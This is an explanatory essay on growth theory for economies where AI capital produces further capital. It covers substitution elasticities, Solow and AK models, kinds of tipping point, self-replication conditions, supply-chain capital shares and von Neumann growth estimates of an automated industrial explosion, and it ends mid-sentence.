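# Tipping Points in Economies Where AI Capital Produces Further Capital

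## Capital, labour and three kinds of tipping point

Economies produce goods and services by combining people's work with capital, meaning buildings, machines and software produced earlier. AI capital is the part of this capital, such as data centres and robots, that does work people would otherwise do. If AI capital could build and maintain more AI capital, and earn enough to pay for it, growth might stop depending on how many people work and how much they save. Models in growth theory, the branch of economics that studies output over decades, describe when this could happen. People often call the change a tipping point, but the term has at least three meanings.

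If robots in a factory could build a complete copy of it, including the robots and machine tools, in two years, and every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand factories after twenty years. Several things could slow this growth. Machines wear out, so some of the output only replaces old equipment. The owners, who need not be the AI systems that run the factories, may spend the proceeds instead of reinvesting them. Ore, electricity or building sites may run short. The factories may also still need people. If each one needs fifty human technicians and the country has 50,000 of them, the 1,001st factory will stand idle. Growth theory covers this last limit most fully, and it is the one AI might remove, provided that machines can also do the human work further up the supply chain.

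### Output, wages and substitution

Economists summarise what an economy can make with a production function, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output per year, K is the capital stock and L is labour. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) sets out the usual assumptions. The first is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The second is diminishing returns to each input alone. When the number of machines grows but the workforce stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the one before. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* illustrates this with hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to swing them.

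An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, because a firm that paid less would lose the worker or the machine to a rival. The labour share is total wages divided by total output. In developed countries about a third of income has historically gone to capital and the rest to labour.

What happens to those shares as capital piles up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ per cent more of it per worker. The same relation works in reverse: if capital per worker rises by 1 per cent, its price relative to the wage must fall by 1/σ per cent before firms will employ all of it. As an illustration, start with a labour share of 67 per cent, double the capital per worker, and hold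 σ constant:

- With σ = 0.5, capital's relative price falls to a quarter of its old level and the labour share rises to 80 per cent.
- With σ = 2, capital's relative price falls only to 71 per cent of its old level and the labour share drops to 59 per cent.

At σ = 1 the two effects cancel and the shares do not change. Economists call a production function with this property Cobb–Douglas. Trammell and Korinek give everyday examples of σ below and above 1. Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

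*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) is a later and more technical version of the same survey. It reports that the evidence so far puts σ at or below one for capital and labour in general. Much of the argument about AI is over whether σ will stay there.

### Why accumulation normally runs out of force

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out what happens when an economy saves a constant fraction of its income and turns the savings into capital. Solow let the workforce grow at a steady rate and counted output after wear and tear. With a fixed workforce, and with wear written out separately, the argument comes down to one equation:

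dK/dt = sY − δK

Here s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the capital stock that wears out each year. Investment adds sY to the stock, and depreciation removes δK. Depreciation grows in proportion to the stock, but output grows less than proportionally because of diminishing returns.

In an invented example, output is the cube root of capital (a Cobb–Douglas economy with one unit of labour and a capital share of one third), s is 20 per cent and δ is 5 per cent. When K is 1, output is 1, investment is 0.20 and wear is 0.05, so the capital stock grows by 15 per cent a year. When K is 4, investment is 0.32 and wear is 0.20, so growth is only 3 per cent. When K is 8, investment and wear are both 0.40, and the stock stops growing. The economy is then in a steady state, meaning that it stays there if nothing disturbs it. This steady state is also stable, because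 an economy that starts with more than 8 units of capital loses more to wear than it adds, and its stock shrinks back towards 8.

If s doubles to 40 per cent, capital settles at about 22.6 and output rises by 41 per cent, but growth then stops again. *Growth Theory and After*, Solow's Nobel lecture (1987), describes this result as a break with the earlier theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In Solow's model, extra saving raises growth temporarily and the level of output permanently, but the permanent growth rate of output per worker comes entirely from technology.

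With σ below one the limit is harsher, because output approaches a ceiling that depends on labour alone, however much capital the economy owns. Rich countries have escaped this limit by making each hour of labour more effective, by roughly 2 per cent a year according to Trammell and Korinek. This growth in the effective workforce allowed capital to keep growing too.

### Why it need not when capital does labour's work

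Solow assumes in a footnote that "capital cannot be used to produce labor", and this is the assumption that matters most here. The robot factory in effect breaks it. If a robot can do anything a worker can, building robots adds to the workforce, so no shortage of workers develops to make each additional tool less useful.

The simplest version treats machines and people as perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

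B is what a worker produces in a year, and A is what a unit of capital produces, which Trammell and Korinek interpret as the number of machines a machine can build per year. Returns to capital no longer diminish, since the thousandth machine adds as much as the first. The accumulation equation then implies that the growth rate settles at sA − δ once capital is large. Economists call this the AK case because output becomes roughly proportional to capital. In this case, a higher saving rate raises growth permanently, a Harrod–Domar result that Solow had found implausible.

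In the AK case, growth continues indefinitely only if the economy saves enough for sA to exceed depreciation. Suppose, again for illustration, that A is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. If the economy saves 30 per cent of its income, sA is 0.09, which is less than depreciation, so capital settles at a finite level, maintained partly by saving out of wages. If the economy saves 40 per cent, sA is 0.12, and growth tends towards 2 per cent a year for as long as the assumptions hold. That rate does not depend on the workforce. The labour share falls towards zero because wages stay where they were while output keeps rising. If A improves, growth accelerates.

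The result doesn't depend on perfect substitution, which is an extreme assumption. In one of Solow's worked examples from 1956, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2. The marginal product of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a floor of a². If the saving rate, s, multiplied by a² exceeds the growth rate of the workforce, capital and output per worker rise without limit. The standard model of why accumulation runs out therefore included a case where it doesn't. More generally, accumulation can continue without limit if the floor is high enough for saving to outpace any depreciation and population growth.

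The robot factory argument needs two qualifications. The first is that constant returns to capital and labour rule out any scarce input that nobody can make more of, as Solow acknowledged in the case of land. If production also requires a fixed supply of land or ore, returns to capital diminish again. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this would constrain growth soon, since natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, but they expect it to slow growth somewhat. The second qualification concerns wages, since a robot factory makes capital goods and people may still be needed for haircuts and nursing. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines fully replace labour in making machines, while consumer goods follow a Cobb–Douglas production function. Consumption then grows quickly while the labour share of consumer-goods production stays constant. They set the case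 aside as fragile, but it shows that capital-driven growth does not necessarily make the labour share vanish.

### Three things people call a tipping point

The phrase "tipping point" comes from the study of segregation. According to *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008), Morton Grodzins coined it in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white residents began to leave a neighbourhood en masse. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) trace how the term then spread through the sciences as a loose metaphor for runaway change past a threshold. They recommend keeping it loose because they consider the mathematical definitions proposed since to be too narrow. A loose definition may suit ecologists who need one word for many kinds of collapse, but it hides important differences in growth models.

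A **parameter threshold** is a value of a parameter at which the long-run behaviour of the economy changes in kind. One such threshold is sA = δ, because the economy has a steady state when sA is below δ but none when sA is above it. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related idea called bifurcation tipping, in which a slow change in conditions removes the system's resting state and the system moves to a different one. They note that many definitions of a tipping point also require the change to be abrupt and irreversible.

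The threshold at sA = δ is neither abrupt nor irreversible. Below it, the long-run labour share in the linear model is 1 − sA/δ, which falls smoothly to zero as sA approaches δ. In the example above, a saving rate of 30 per cent gives a labour share of 10 per cent. If sA exceeds δ by a tenth of a percentage point, capital eventually doubles about every seven hundred years, too slowly for anyone living through the change to notice. If saving then falls enough to bring sA back below δ, the steady state returns.

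A **state threshold** is a level of a stock, such as capital, that separates starting points with different long-run outcomes. Nothing about the economy's parameters has to change. The standard toy example is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.3)

where x could stand for the automated share of production. There are steady states at 0, 0.3 and 1. The outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable, so x moves away from 0.3 in whichever direction it already leans. Start at 0.29 and x declines to 0. Start at 0.31 and it climbs to 1. The divergence is slow at first: after five units of time the two paths have only reached about 0.27 and 0.33, and they need another twelve to fourteen to get to 0.1 and 0.9. One of Solow's diagrams has the same structure, with three possible levels of capital per worker, of which the middle one is unstable. An economy that starts below the middle level stays relatively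 poor, and one that starts above it becomes richer, although both have the same technology and the same saving behaviour.

The third meaning is **fast but smooth change**. The logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(1 − x)

produces the S-shaped curve familiar from the spread of new products. Take r = 0.5 per year and start with one firm in ten thousand automated. It takes fourteen years to reach 10 per cent, and then under nine more to go from 10 to 90 per cent. To anyone watching, this looks like a system that suddenly tipped. But there is no threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Starts at 0.29 and 0.31 both end at 1, and the lower one arrives about ten weeks later.

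The three cases differ most clearly in how they respond to intervention. Suppose a one-off subsidy lifts x from 0.29 to 0.31. If 0.3 is a state threshold, the subsidy changes the long-run outcome even though it has ended. On a logistic curve, it brings the same outcome forward by ten weeks. In the linear growth model, a one-time gift of machines changes neither the steady state nor the long-run growth rate, and only a lasting change in s, A or δ can move the economy past its tipping point. A steep rise in automation is consistent with all three cases, so it is not enough to show which policy would work.

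Real systems can combine these kinds of tipping point. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Lamberson and Page distinguish direct tips, in which a gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable, from contextual tips, in which a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another. They argue that contextual tips often make direct ones possible. For example, a steady fall in the price of robots might create a second stable state, and a modest burst of investment could then move the economy into it. Timing also matters. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that stay near their old state long after conditions have made it unsustainable, and others that cross a parameter threshold but avoid tipping because the parameter moves back quickly enough.

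Models of automation differ in which of the three kinds of tipping point they contain. The linear model has a parameter threshold but no state threshold, since every starting stock of capital leads to the same kind of future. Solow's three-level diagram has a state threshold. The logistic curve, for any positive r, has neither. A proof that growth becomes unbounded above some saving rate therefore doesn't establish that the change would be sudden, or that a country could make it permanent with a temporary push.

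### Cascades

The analysis so far treats the economy as a single unit, but firms and governments decide separately whether to automate. A cascade is a process in which each actor's move to automated production makes the next actor's move more likely. The usual starting point is the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each actor joins once enough others have. Suppose there are a hundred firms. The first automates regardless, the second once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on, until all hundred have automated. If the second firm instead waits for two others, only the first firm automates, even though only one firm's threshold has changed.

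A cascade can have its own state threshold. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) derives people's thresholds for taking part from who is in contact with whom. It finds either one stable level of participation or two with an unstable level between them. When there are two stable levels, a slightly larger committed minority can set off a much larger movement.

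Observers can easily see cascades where there are none. Hastings and colleagues point out that one part of a system can tip without bringing down the rest, particularly when the parts are weakly linked. They also discuss the Arab Spring protests, which spread across a region in 2010 and 2011. In some of the more isolated countries, the trigger was arguably a shared pressure, such as rising food prices, more than the example of neighbouring countries. If a hundred firms automated in the same year, the cause would be similarly ambiguous, because they might be reacting to each other or all responding to the same robot prices.

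## When capital can be said to replicate itself

Self-replicating capital, in the strict sense, is capital that other capital of the same kind can produce without human labour at any point in the supply chain, including materials, energy and repairs as well as parts. A robot factory that builds copies of itself from bought-in steel does not meet this definition if people still mine the ore, run the furnace or mend the power lines. No single machine has to do all of this, since a mine, a smelter and a chip plant might replicate themselves jointly even if none of them could do so alone.

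Software that copies itself does not meet the definition. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then uses their processors to plan further break-ins. The virus spreads without human help but creates no new computers.

A workshop that makes its own parts comes closer to replicating itself. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a machine shop of about a cubic metre, with a small two-armed robot and a milling machine, that would build another shop like it in about a year. The estimate assumes that the robot's arms work as fast as a human machinist's, and the shop would still need steel from outside. A supply chain might become self-sufficient in stages. Clark summarises a plan for industry on the Moon in which the first generation of equipment makes gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the sixth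 makes all of its own electronics. Until then, growth would depend on electronics shipped from Earth.

AI that improves its own design is different from capital that replicates itself. In the linear model Y = AK + BL, replication adds to K, while self-improvement raises A, the output of each machine. Replication can sustain growth in that model even if A never changes. Trammell and Korinek find the effects of automated research alone less certain, because the research process may have its own limits. If robots both replicate and improve themselves, their numbers might double in one year and triple in the next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that AI systems are already an integral part of research at the leading AI companies, but a company could automate all of that research and still need people to build its data centres.

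### A condition on the making of robots

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, formalize self-replication. Their model economy produces consumer goods, machines, robot services and education. Each sector combines machines with tasks that either people or robots can do. Machines here are tools such as lathes, which help whoever does the work, whereas robots replace human workers.

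The theory starts from an asymmetry between physical and human capital. Someone with savings can keep buying trucks without limit, but has only one working life to sell. Training for any one job brings diminishing returns, and moving to another job may require new skills. Ray and Mookherjee also consider people who can keep getting better at the same job forever. Their results still hold if each further gain in skill becomes costly enough.

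The self-replication condition applies only to the sector that makes robot services. Let ν be the amount of a task that one unit of robot services can do with no human help. Set the price of robot services at 1, so that a unit of the task costs 1/ν when robots do it. Let η be the rent on a machine, and let c be the lowest cost of making one unit of robot services at these prices. With a single task, the condition is

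lim c(η, 1/ν) < 1 as η → 0

and with several tasks, each has its own ν. In words, once machines are almost free, making one unit of robot services must use up less than one unit of robot services.

In one example, robot services are produced according to 2kλ/(k + λ), where k is machines and λ is tasks. Output can never exceed 2λ, however many machines there are. If robots do all the tasks, one unit of robot services can produce at most 2ν new units. At ν = 0.4 the maximum is 0.8, so a robot population left to itself would shrink. The condition holds when ν is above 0.5. The elasticity of substitution between machines and tasks, σ, is 0.5 in this example. When σ is 1 or more, the condition holds automatically.

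The condition matters because it cuts the link between wages and the price of robots. If people had to do some of the work of making robots, every rise in wages would make robots dearer too, and firms would have less reason to switch. When the condition holds, robot makers can always fall back on a process that involves no people, so the price of robots cannot rise above the cost of that process. Measured in machine rents, the ceiling p solves

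p = c(1, p/ν)

with p on both sides because robots help to make robots. Solving this for the example gives a ceiling of about 5.8 when ν is 1, about 66 when ν is 0.6, and more than 5,000 when ν is 0.51. At one half there is no ceiling at all. A technology that only just meets the condition may therefore cap the price of robots at a level too high to matter.

Somebody also has to keep buying machines. Ray and Mookherjee require at least some households to be patient enough to keep saving even when the return on capital is at its lowest possible level. Suppose, for example, that machine output is the square root of k times λ and that δ, the depreciation rate, is 5 per cent a year. When ν is 1, a machine never costs more than 4.8 times its annual rent, so it earns at least 21 per cent a year before depreciation, and the economy keeps growing if some households will save at that return. When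 ν is 0.6, robots can still make robots, but a machine's cost can climb to 21 times its annual rent. The return before depreciation then falls below 5 per cent, which doesn't cover depreciation, so accumulation stops however patient the savers are.

### How the labour share falls while wages rise

If the condition holds and saving continues, income per person grows without limit. Because the supply of human labour is fixed, robots must do nearly all of the additional work in any sector that keeps growing, and labour's share of income in that sector tends to zero.

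Workers can still retrain and move to sectors that have not yet been automated, where pay may be very high. Whether this preserves the overall labour share depends on what people buy. Ray and Mookherjee assume that as households become very rich, the fraction of their spending that goes to each good approaches a constant, a property called asymptotic homotheticity. The sectors not yet automated then receive too little spending to support everyone who might move there, and the economy-wide labour share tends to zero as well.

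Displacement is gradual if there are always some occupations where people far outperform robots, because firms then always have sectors left to automate. Wages can rise throughout. When retraining costs have an upper limit, Ray and Mookherjee show that every worker's wage grows without bound if robots' efficiency relative to people has no positive minimum across occupations. If there is such a minimum, wages eventually stop rising relative to machine rents. In the first case, for example, suppose national income grows by 4 per cent a year and total wages by 2 per cent. After fifty years, total wages are 2.7 times as high, but a labour share that began at 60 per cent has fallen to 23 per cent.

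The condition for self-replication is a parameter threshold, and crossing it need not produce a visible break. In the worked example, labour keeps half of income for ever if ν is one half or less. Above that threshold, given enough patience, labour's share gradually falls towards zero. An earlier draft, *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2020), distinguishes this from the better-known idea of a singularity, in which output per person becomes infinite at a finite date.

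The assumption about spending looks to me like the weakest part of the argument.

Ray and Mookherjee's clearest counterexample to their own result also concerns this point. In it, consumers spread their spending evenly over n goods, n rises with income, and automation reaches only the first √n goods. When n is 100, firms have automated ten goods, which make up a tenth of spending. When n is 10,000, they have automated a hundred, which make up only a hundredth. Firms eventually automate every good, but new goods arrive faster than firms automate old ones, so labour keeps its share. Ray and Mookherjee reply that goods made by people would also become steadily more expensive, which tends to push buyers towards other things.

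Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that demand for human services will probably slow the fall in the labour share without preventing it. Machines can become extremely numerous, while there is never more than one worker per person, so people might come to value another machine-made good very little and spend heavily on human company or performance. But many goods that do not depend on human workers may also stay scarce, and these would compete for the same spending.

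Some activities, such as live music, may need people by definition. Labour's long-run share of income then cannot exceed the share of spending on those activities. Invention could also favour workers, and some growth models keep the labour share stable by assuming that new tasks always suit people first. Ray and Mookherjee instead assume that inventors have equal opportunities to improve people, robots and machines. Inventors earn more by improving whatever firms spend most on, and firms spend more and more on machines as capital accumulates, so progress does not end up favouring people.

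### Following a dollar through the supply chain

Ray and Mookherjee assume that robots could already do every task at some cost, and that a burger chain employs people because wages make it worthwhile. They cite a commentator's forecast in support, but no measurements. In *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, Trammell proposes measuring how much of a product's supply chain still pays people. The network-adjusted private capital share is the fraction of a dollar spent on the product that ends up with owners of capital instead of workers, once the dollar is traced back through all the suppliers.

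An invented economy with two industries shows the method. Each industry divides a dollar of revenue as follows:

| Use of each dollar | Robot maker | Metal producer |
|---|---|---|
| Robots bought as inputs | 0 cents | 20 cents |
| Metal bought as inputs | 50 cents | 0 cents |
| Owners | 36 cents | 18 cents |
| Wages | 9 cents | 54 cents |
| Taxes | 5 cents | 8 cents |

Within the robot factory, owners receive 36 of the 45 cents paid to owners and workers, or 80 per cent. But half of the dollar goes to the metal producer, which spends 10 cents of it on robots. The robot maker spends 5 of those 10 cents on metal, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Across all rounds, the robot maker receives about $1.11 and the metal producer about 56 cents. The total exceeds a dollar because the same money passes through several firms.

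Matrix algebra does the sum in one step. Let D be the table of input purchases, with a column for each buying industry, and let v be a list with 1 for robots and 0 for metal. The industries' total receipts are

v + Dv + D²v + … = (I − D)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix and (I − D)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, after the economist Wassily Leontief. Multiplying each industry's receipts by its payments to owners and workers gives 50 cents for owners and 40 cents for workers, with 10 cents going in tax. Trammell leaves tax out so that a change in the tax code does not look like automation. The network-adjusted share is therefore 50/90, or 56 per cent. If the robot maker replaced its whole workforce and its owners kept the wages, the share would rise only to 67 per cent, because people would still produce the metal.

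Trammell applies this to US data covering 71 industries. Robots have no category of their own, and the nearest is computer and electronic products. Capital's share in that category showed no trend in the decades up to 2023, staying at around 40 per cent, which is close to its share in the whole economy. Trammell also uses international data, which are older but follow supply chains across borders, to check whether imports are hiding a trend. Trammell describes the figures as provisional and asks others to check them.

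The industry with the highest share is usually crude oil, because most of the price of a barrel goes to whoever owns the oil field, and the accounts treat natural resources as capital. Extracting oil still takes workers, so a high share doesn't show that an industry can produce without them. Profits from market power also raise the share. If a chip designer raised its prices, the share would go up even with the same people at work.

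More generally, payments are a poor guide to what production physically requires. A plant with a billion dollars of revenue might pay one engineer $200,000 and stop within a week if the engineer left. Wages would be a negligible share of its revenue, but the plant would not be self-replicating. Conversely, if people are cheaper than robots that could do the same jobs, wages will remain a high share of payments even though a process without people exists. The flat 40 per cent therefore does not refute Ray and Mookherjee's condition, which concerns the techniques available to firms, including ones that nobody uses yet.

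The calculation also leaves out the wages of people who build durable equipment. D covers only intermediate inputs, such as metal and electricity. National accounts treat a machine that lasts for years as investment, and count the revenue that pays for it as income to the plant's owners. Trammell writes that a good with a share of 100 per cent could go on multiplying if everyone died, but a good could reach that share while people still built all the long-lived machines in its supply chain. Treating wear on equipment as a purchase from equipment makers would fix this, and would probably lower the 40 per cent figure. Trammell does acknowledge another omission, public services such as roads and courts, which the supply chain may need but firms do not buy directly.

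### How many people the machines still need

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) uses a thought experiment, rather than payments, to define self-sufficiency. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Better software might let the systems fit more copies onto existing chips for a time, but after that they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build power stations, while repairing everything they already had.

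Whether capital can be said to replicate itself depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Cotra explains in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI might be capable of running a power grid, but if people still did the physical maintenance, it might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to keep the power on. Cotra expects the gap between capability and installation to be short because companies would race to automate their own production.

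Forecasts of when AI will no longer need humans differ by decades. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty. Both forecasts are personal judgements rather than results from a model of the supply chain.

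Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about physical work. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because their control software is poor, which better AI could fix. Lee points to weak hands, short battery life and frequent repairs, and expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots will take ten to twenty years. Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of the technicians who keep chip plants running. Cotra answers that firms have a strong incentive to train AI on that work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

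The last few human tasks may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person on hand for the rest. Those people would have to be spread around the world, since a worker in Taiwan cannot clear a blockage in a Chilean mine. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to map the production chain and track the number as it falls. Nobody has yet made such a count, which would include the indispensable engineer whom Trammell's measure misses.

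A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path to automation into three stages. At "adequacy", machines can keep a sector going without people, however badly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. Cotra applies these stages separately to AI research and AI production, and expects research to pass through them first. If each copy took decades to build, machines at adequacy in production could replicate themselves in the strict sense and still barely affect economic growth.

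## How fast an economy of machines could grow

Self-replicating capital multiplies faster when each new unit ties up less existing capital. Calculating its growth rate requires counting the capital in mines and power stations as well as factories. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate such a rate for a whole economy. In his model, a fixed set of production methods turns goods into other goods, and producers reinvest everything they make. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which the output of all goods can grow together under these conditions.

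QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes an economy with two tables, which show how much of each good every process uses up in a period and how much it yields at the end. The growth problem is to choose how intensively to run each process so that the output of every good is at least α times the amount used, with α as large as possible. The matching price problem is to find the lowest interest rate at which no process earns more than that rate. If no group of goods can be produced without the others, both problems have the same answer, so the economy's growth rate equals its interest rate.

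### An economy with two goods

Suppose an economy has only machines and materials, and a machine can work either in a workshop or in a mine. A machine in the workshop builds 0.6 new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of materials for each. A machine in the mine extracts 12 tonnes of materials a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, so δ is 0.1.

Building one machine a year takes 1/0.6 = 1.67 machines in the workshop and 10/12 = 0.83 in the mine, or 2.5 altogether. Each machine therefore yields 0.4 new ones a year, and after wear the stock grows at

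g = 1/(1/0.6 + 10/12) − 0.1 = 0.3

The growth rate is 30 per cent a year, compounded continuously, so the stock doubles every 2.3 years. This equals the linear model's growth rate, sA − δ, when the saving rate s is one. Von Neumann's method gives the value of A, here 0.4, from the details of production.

Growth at 30 per cent a year requires two machines in the workshop for every one in the mine. If nine-tenths of the machines were in the workshop and could not be moved, the mine could supply materials for only 0.12 new machines a year per existing machine. The stock would at first grow by 2 per cent a year, and growth would speed up only as new machines went into the mine. Doubling the speed of the workshop machines raises the best growth rate to 50 per cent, but even infinitely fast ones could not raise it above 110 per cent, because the mine would still need 0.83 machines for each one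 built per year.

### From two goods to 398

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series on the forum LessWrong. With all output reinvested, the equation is

x = Dx + Wx + gHx

where x lists the annual output of each industry and D is the same kind of table of input purchases that Trammell uses. H records the equipment and buildings that each industry must hold per dollar of annual output, and W records how much of them wears out each year. Whatever remains after input purchases and wear becomes new capital, gHx. Binder finds the largest g for which the equation has a solution with positive outputs.

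H and W cover the long-lived equipment that Trammell's measure leaves out. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities. The production data come from the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries. Binder keeps the 398 whose products the tables also track. Capital stock figures exist only for about 70 broader groups, so every industry in a group gets the same capital requirement per dollar of output.

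If labour were free, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year with equipment used as it is now. It would be 0.77 if plants ran at full capacity within their existing shifts. It would be 0.85 under Binder's "emergency" benchmark, in which plants run day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. If they ran 168 hours a week without stopping, it would be 1.38. Binder expects automated plants to fall between the last two cases.

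In practice, the machines that replace workers cost money. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, so it replaces about four full-time workers. Every job also needs computing power. A server with eight AI chips, plus its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is based on researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

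These costs lower the emergency rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. At that rate, output multiplies by 2.2 in a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. The figure is slightly lower than in Binder's first version because a May 2026 revision made the robot and computing costs more realistic. With robot and computing costs ten times as high, the emergency rate is 0.46. At today's equipment use it is 0.33, and output takes just over two years to double.

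Costs could be more than ten times higher. Carlsmith's plausible range for computing spans a factor of ten thousand, so its upper end is about a hundred times the central estimate. In a forum comment, Binder (posting as djbinder) accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall before long.

Today's economy has the same factories but grows by only a few per cent a year. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that it lacks the workers to staff many more, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20. Robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

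Results for other rich countries are similar. Using coarser data and assuming labour is free, Binder gets an average of 0.54 a year, with Germany lowest at 0.39. Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures look unreliable. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) separately estimates that fully automated industry could replicate itself about once a year with current physical technology. These estimates support each other on the speed of replication, but they all assume full automation.

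### Ore, oil, waiting and consumption

Binder then adds several things that slow growth. Each row of the table includes the adjustments in the rows above it, and the figures are annual growth rates.

| Adjustment | Equipment used as now | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
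| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Miners dug ore containing about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and dig about 0.5 per cent today. An economy ten times the present size would push them towards 0.15 per cent, close to the point where copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals and extraction takes at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron, which a fast-growing economy needs in far larger amounts, is abundant.

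Oil is a bigger problem. Producers could still recover about 1,500 billion barrels worldwide. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion, and a fivefold increase would take more than producers could recover. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do ruinous damage to the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity instead, the emergency rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, even at the costs projected for 2030.

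Both figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, which allows for depletion and cleaner power by doubling the capital that mining and fossil fuels need. The table's lower rows therefore look optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Four hours of storage is also too little to supply a solar grid overnight, and adding batteries would slow growth further.

Lags matter more the faster an economy grows, because capital locked up in a half-built factory could otherwise have been multiplying. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder illustrates this with a single industry whose output becomes usable capital only after a delay of T years. Ignoring wear, the growth rate solves

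g = Ae^(−gT)

If A is 0.8, growth is 0.80 with no delay, 0.59 with a delay of six months and 0.38 with a delay of two years. With the two-year delay, doubling A raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54, so better machines cannot fully make up for slow construction. The table assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The effective lag is about half the building time because materials arrive throughout construction.

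Consumption takes the largest share of the remaining growth. In HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, if owners save a fraction s of their profits after subtracting wear, growth equals s times the interest rate. If owners in the two-good economy consumed half their profits, growth would fall from 30 to 15 per cent.

To choose s, Binder uses the Ramsey model, the standard economic model of optimal saving. In it, growth is (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the maximum rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2. In Binder's illustration, growth falls from the emergency rate of 0.59 a year to 0.32, which doubles the economy every 2.2 years. Binder's August essay gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of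 goods to people.

All these figures assume that industry keeps using the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed for expensive human workers. Firms with no human workers could leave out offices and driver's cabs, and could return to older methods that used more labour and less capital. If labour is free, the US tables for 1947 give a growth rate more than twice the rate from the 2017 tables. Allowing for such changes, Binder estimates a maximum rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This range is less certain than the earlier figures because part of it depends on how much cheaper engineers could make short-lived equipment. For that, Binder uses estimates by the AI model Claude that are not based on measurements.

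### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but the United States makes far too little machinery and metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long correcting that mix would take. He uses a 71-sector model, keeps consumption at today's level, and searches for the investment plan that reaches fast growth soonest.

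Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Of the industries that growth depends on, energy grows slowest, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if equipment is used as it is now, and 2.4 years at emergency rates of use, but these figures leave out construction lags. With a half-year lag and half of output saved, the first doubling at emergency rates takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30 per cent saved, the first takes nearly seven years. Stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts would shorten this by a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

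The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. Suppose investors put a fraction f of national output each year into an automated sector that grows at rate g and needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output. That sector matches the original economy after

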